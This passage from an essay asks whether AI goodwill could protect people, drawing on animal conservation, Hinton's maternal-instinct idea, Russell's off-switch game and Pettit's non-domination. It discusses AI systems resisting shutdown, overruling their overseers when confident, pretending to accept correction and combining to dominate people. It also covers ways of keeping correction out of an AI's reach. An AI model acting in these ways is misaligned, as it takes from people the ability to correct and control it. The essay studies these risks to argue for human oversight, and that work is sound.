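These measures mainly cover what companies do, while *AI-Enabled Coups* also covers what heads of state might do. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't stop a government from replacing its soldiers with agents that never refuse an order.

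## Protection that rests on the stronger party's goodwill

If people could not hurt AI agents, be useful to them, or hold them to any rule, people would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures, safe only as long as the agents cared about them. Most other animals already depend on people in roughly this way, so how people treat animals is some evidence of how much protection goodwill gives.

### Gorillas and chickens

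Human protection probably saved the mountain gorilla. Only 242 remained in the Virunga Mountains of central Africa in 1981, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). There were 480 by 2010 and 604 in the next census. Another 459 live in and around Bwindi in Uganda, according to Virunga National Park, for a total of 1,063. A Ugandan official says in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) that early results from a newer census show further growth.

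To protect the gorillas, trackers follow many families every day, vets treat injured animals in the forest, and rangers remove snares. More than 200 of Virunga's rangers have died on duty over the past century. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) found that Virunga gorillas with this daily care increased by about 4% a year, while those with only ordinary protection slowly declined. Protecting the gorillas also harmed some people. When Uganda created its gorilla parks in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived in those forests for generations, and most of them got no land in return.

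But the gorillas also bring in money. In 2017 Rwanda doubled the price of a permit to $1,500 for about an hour with a gorilla family. The Observer's *Gorilla tourism quietly rebuilding communities around Bwindi* (2026) describes the jobs and steady income that tourism brings to people living nearby. Mountain gorillas are therefore partly like the bad-tempered cook, whose employer needs him, and their recovery isn't due to goodwill alone.

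Eastern lowland gorillas are closely related to mountain gorillas and just as appealing, but their numbers fell by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, as Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) reports. The causes were poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. Most people wish these gorillas well, but that does little to protect them when nobody can stop the few who shoot them or clear their forest.

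People treat farmed animals very differently. They kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens, which typically live for about six weeks. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, 2018) estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the total weight of mammals, people 36% and wild mammals 4%. A revised estimate by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) puts wild mammals nearer 6%, but two-thirds of that is whales and other sea mammals. According to the same group's later work, wild mammals weighed about as much in 1850 as people and their domestic mammals combined.

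These figures measure weight, not suffering, and part of the change comes from people breeding more cattle rather than killing wild animals. Even so, far more animals live on farms than in the care of people who want nothing from them.

### What decides which animals people protect

Which animals people protect seems to depend more on familiarity and affection than on the animals' intelligence. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, but South Korea passed a law in 2024 to end the dog-meat trade, and South Koreans eat more pork than any other meat.

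Protection also depends heavily on how much the stronger party must give up. Whalers nearly exterminated humpbacks while whale oil was valuable. By the time governments voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, so most countries gave up little. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil have since recovered from a few hundred to about 25,000, partly because people no longer had a use for them. People usually offer less kindness when it requires a greater sacrifice. Nearly 63% of Californian voters backed a 2018 law that gave hens, pigs and calves more room, but the animals still go to slaughter.

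If AI agents cared about people as people care about animals, human safety would depend on how much the agents had to give up to protect us. That fits Mohseni's result that an AI needs to be more aligned as the resources it gives up become more valuable to it. The agents might also care more about the species than about its members. The mountain gorilla is one of conservation's great successes, yet its population is only about a thousand. An AI that cared about humanity in the same way might be content to keep a few thousand people in good conditions.

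The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because gorillas had no part in forming human goals. AI developers choose what their systems learn from, and they test and retrain those systems. Human concern for animals is probably a by-product of feelings that evolved for children and companions, whereas developers can aim for concern directly and might produce a much stronger kind. But they can't code a goal into a system, so they reward good behaviour instead, and a system may learn to behave well without caring about anyone. Training on human writing could also teach a system people's kindness along with the exceptions they make to it, since that writing includes arguments for animal rights and recipes for veal.

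### Hinton's mothers

In an August 2025 speech reported by Fortune (2025), Geoffrey Hinton argued that any intelligent agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He said people shouldn't try to remain the dominant force, and that developers should instead give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it cares about people. A mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, since the mother gets up when the baby cries.

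The main objection is that a mother's care has causes that AI lacks. Natural selection favoured mothers who looked after their young, because the young carried their genes, and pregnancy changes a mother's hormones and brain. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton himself says he doesn't know how to build such instincts into AI.

A defender can point to adoptive parents, who love children they aren't genetically related to. Care can evidently extend beyond the conditions that first produced it, and training doesn't have to repeat evolution. This is a good reason to think that caring AI is possible, but developers would still have to work out how to make it and how to distinguish it from AI that has only learned to sound caring.

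Even real maternal care might not be what people want from AI. Mothers usually put their own children first, so an AI devoted to its users might neglect everyone else. A baby also has very limited control: it can get its mother to feed it, but it can't choose where the family lives. Hinton partly concedes this in saying that "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). Children eventually grow up and leave home, whereas people might remain in the AI's care permanently. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

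### Russell's uncertain machines

Stuart Russell's proposal would leave more decisions to people. In *Human Compatible*, he suggests that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. If its owner reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want. So, unlike the coffee-fetching machine with its fixed goal, it has a reason to let her switch it off.

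Russell worked out the reasoning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth 10 to its owner if she wants it and −15 if she doesn't. It can act at once, or wait and let her decide. She isn't perfect, and makes the right decision nine times in ten. If q is the machine's confidence that she wants the action, the two choices are worth

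acting at once = 10q − 15(1 − q)

letting her decide = 0.9 × 10q − 0.1 × 15(1 − q)

| Machine's confidence that she wants it | Value of acting at once | Value of letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 8.8 | 8.5 |

Above about 93%, the machine does better by ignoring her, because it expects her mistakes to do more harm than its own. The main objection to the proposal is that a machine that keeps learning grows more confident, so it defers less as it becomes more capable. This is harmless if the machine is right about what she wants, but if its designers made an error in how it learns, it could become confident and wrong, and then overrule the one person able to correct it. Ryan Carey gave examples of such failures in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018).

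Russell proposes starting the machine with a very wide range of possible preferences, so that it never completely rules out the true ones. People also change their minds, and there are billions of them, so even a very capable machine would have plenty left to learn. Both factors make false certainty less likely but can't exclude it, because the machine also needs a correct model of how behaviour reveals preferences. For example, a man who lights a cigarette may badly want to give up smoking. Russell's method therefore looks more dependable for machines that still have a lot to learn about people than for those that are already nearly certain what people want.

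### The slave with a kind master

Suppose that one of these proposals worked, and a much stronger AI treated everyone well. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has an argument that something would still be wrong. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes the ancient Roman image of a slave with a kind and gentle master. Pettit thinks the slave isn't free at all, even if his master leaves him alone, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop him. On this view, being free takes more than not being interfered with.

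The slave may be left alone for now but lacks non-domination, which is security against another's arbitrary interference. Domination in Pettit's sense is different from dominance. A state is far stronger than any of its citizens, but it doesn't dominate them if they share control over how it uses its strength.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the example of a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and so avoids trouble. His life improves, but it would be odd to say that he is becoming freer. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will also adapt his behaviour to what he thinks his master wants, so the master can control him without giving an order. Similarly, a parliament might quietly drop a bill because an AI running the country's power grid might object. On this view, the remedy is to reduce the master's power, because he would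 still be a master even if he became kinder.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that someone dominates you only if they have the power to interfere and know that they have it. An AI that nobody has built yet may therefore be a danger, but it doesn't dominate anyone. The same condition applies to groups. Pettit imagines a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him up. By this test, separate AI agents that could win by joining forces would dominate people only once each could count on the others' support.

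Pettit, too, accepts less than perfect security, as long as people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people couldn't do this with a superintelligent AI, however friendly it was. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow objects that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. They might be healthy and rich and run their own towns, but an AI that could overrule them whenever it liked would still dominate them, even if it never harmed them. He concludes that this gives people a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence, even if they could make it friendly.

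### Whether welfare is enough

Some people would happily accept the pet's position. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that he wanted people to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". The argument for his view is that unused power doesn't make anyone's life worse. A father whose daughter survived leukaemia because of an AI's discovery might not care much that the AI could have let her die.

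The kind master may also be a misleading example. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of slavery "heavily overdetermined". Slaves have usually suffered violence, forced labour and the loss of their families, so people's horror at slavery doesn't show that unchecked power is bad by itself.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that the same reasoning would oblige people to hope there is no God, not even a perfectly good one. He also imagines a future in which a decadent humanity decides to destroy every civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that could stop this would dominate people, but the future with that AI is plainly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could ever rightly stop them. He compares this with parents, who must hold some unchecked power over their children to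 care for them properly.

An atheist may be willing to hope that there is no God. The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks, because courts can take a child away from a cruel parent, but nobody could take humanity away from a cruel AI. Luck's story also assumes that the AI judges correctly when to step in. He admits he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

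People who value non-domination and people who care only about welfare disagree less in practice than in theory. Nobody can guarantee that an AI's goodwill will last, so someone who cares only about welfare also has a reason to want a check on the AI. The two views conflict only if the goodwill is certain, and in that case the welfare view seems stronger. Non-domination can't be all that matters, because hardly anyone would want to live in a community that regulated every detail of life, even if its rules were fair and well known, so that nobody had arbitrary power over anyone.

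### Would an AI that accepts correction still be a master?

An AI that reliably accepted correction might seem to satisfy both sides. In one of Pettit's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob has power over her, but he uses it on her terms, so he doesn't dominate her. An AI could likewise be much stronger than people and still use its strength only as they instructed.

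Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a formal right to override an AI isn't enough if people lack the practical ability to do it. He discusses Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't. An AI that could defeat everyone, and gave way only because it chose to, would face no such pressure. By a strict reading of Pettit's standard, people would still depend on its will.

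Sparrow thinks only an AI that couldn't turn against people would meet the standard, and he doubts that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent. Luck replies that most people could never want to torture a child, yet they are still agents. If an AI's willingness to accept correction were that firm, it would come close to meeting the standard, especially since domination is a matter of degree. However, developers can't yet show that any disposition is that firm, and an AI that was only pretending to accept correction would look the same until it refused.

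It would be safer to keep some of the means of correction out of the AI's reach, for example by having people control its power supply and maintain older systems that could take over its work. People would then no longer rely only on the AI's willingness to be corrected. They would also need to know when to step in. Rost points out that people might be unable to understand an AI's reasons even if it disclosed all of them. If so, they might not be able to tell its good decisions from its bad ones, and the right to reverse them would be of little use.

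Pettit's standard also requires people to share that control equally, so an AI that only one company's directors could overrule wouldn't meet it.
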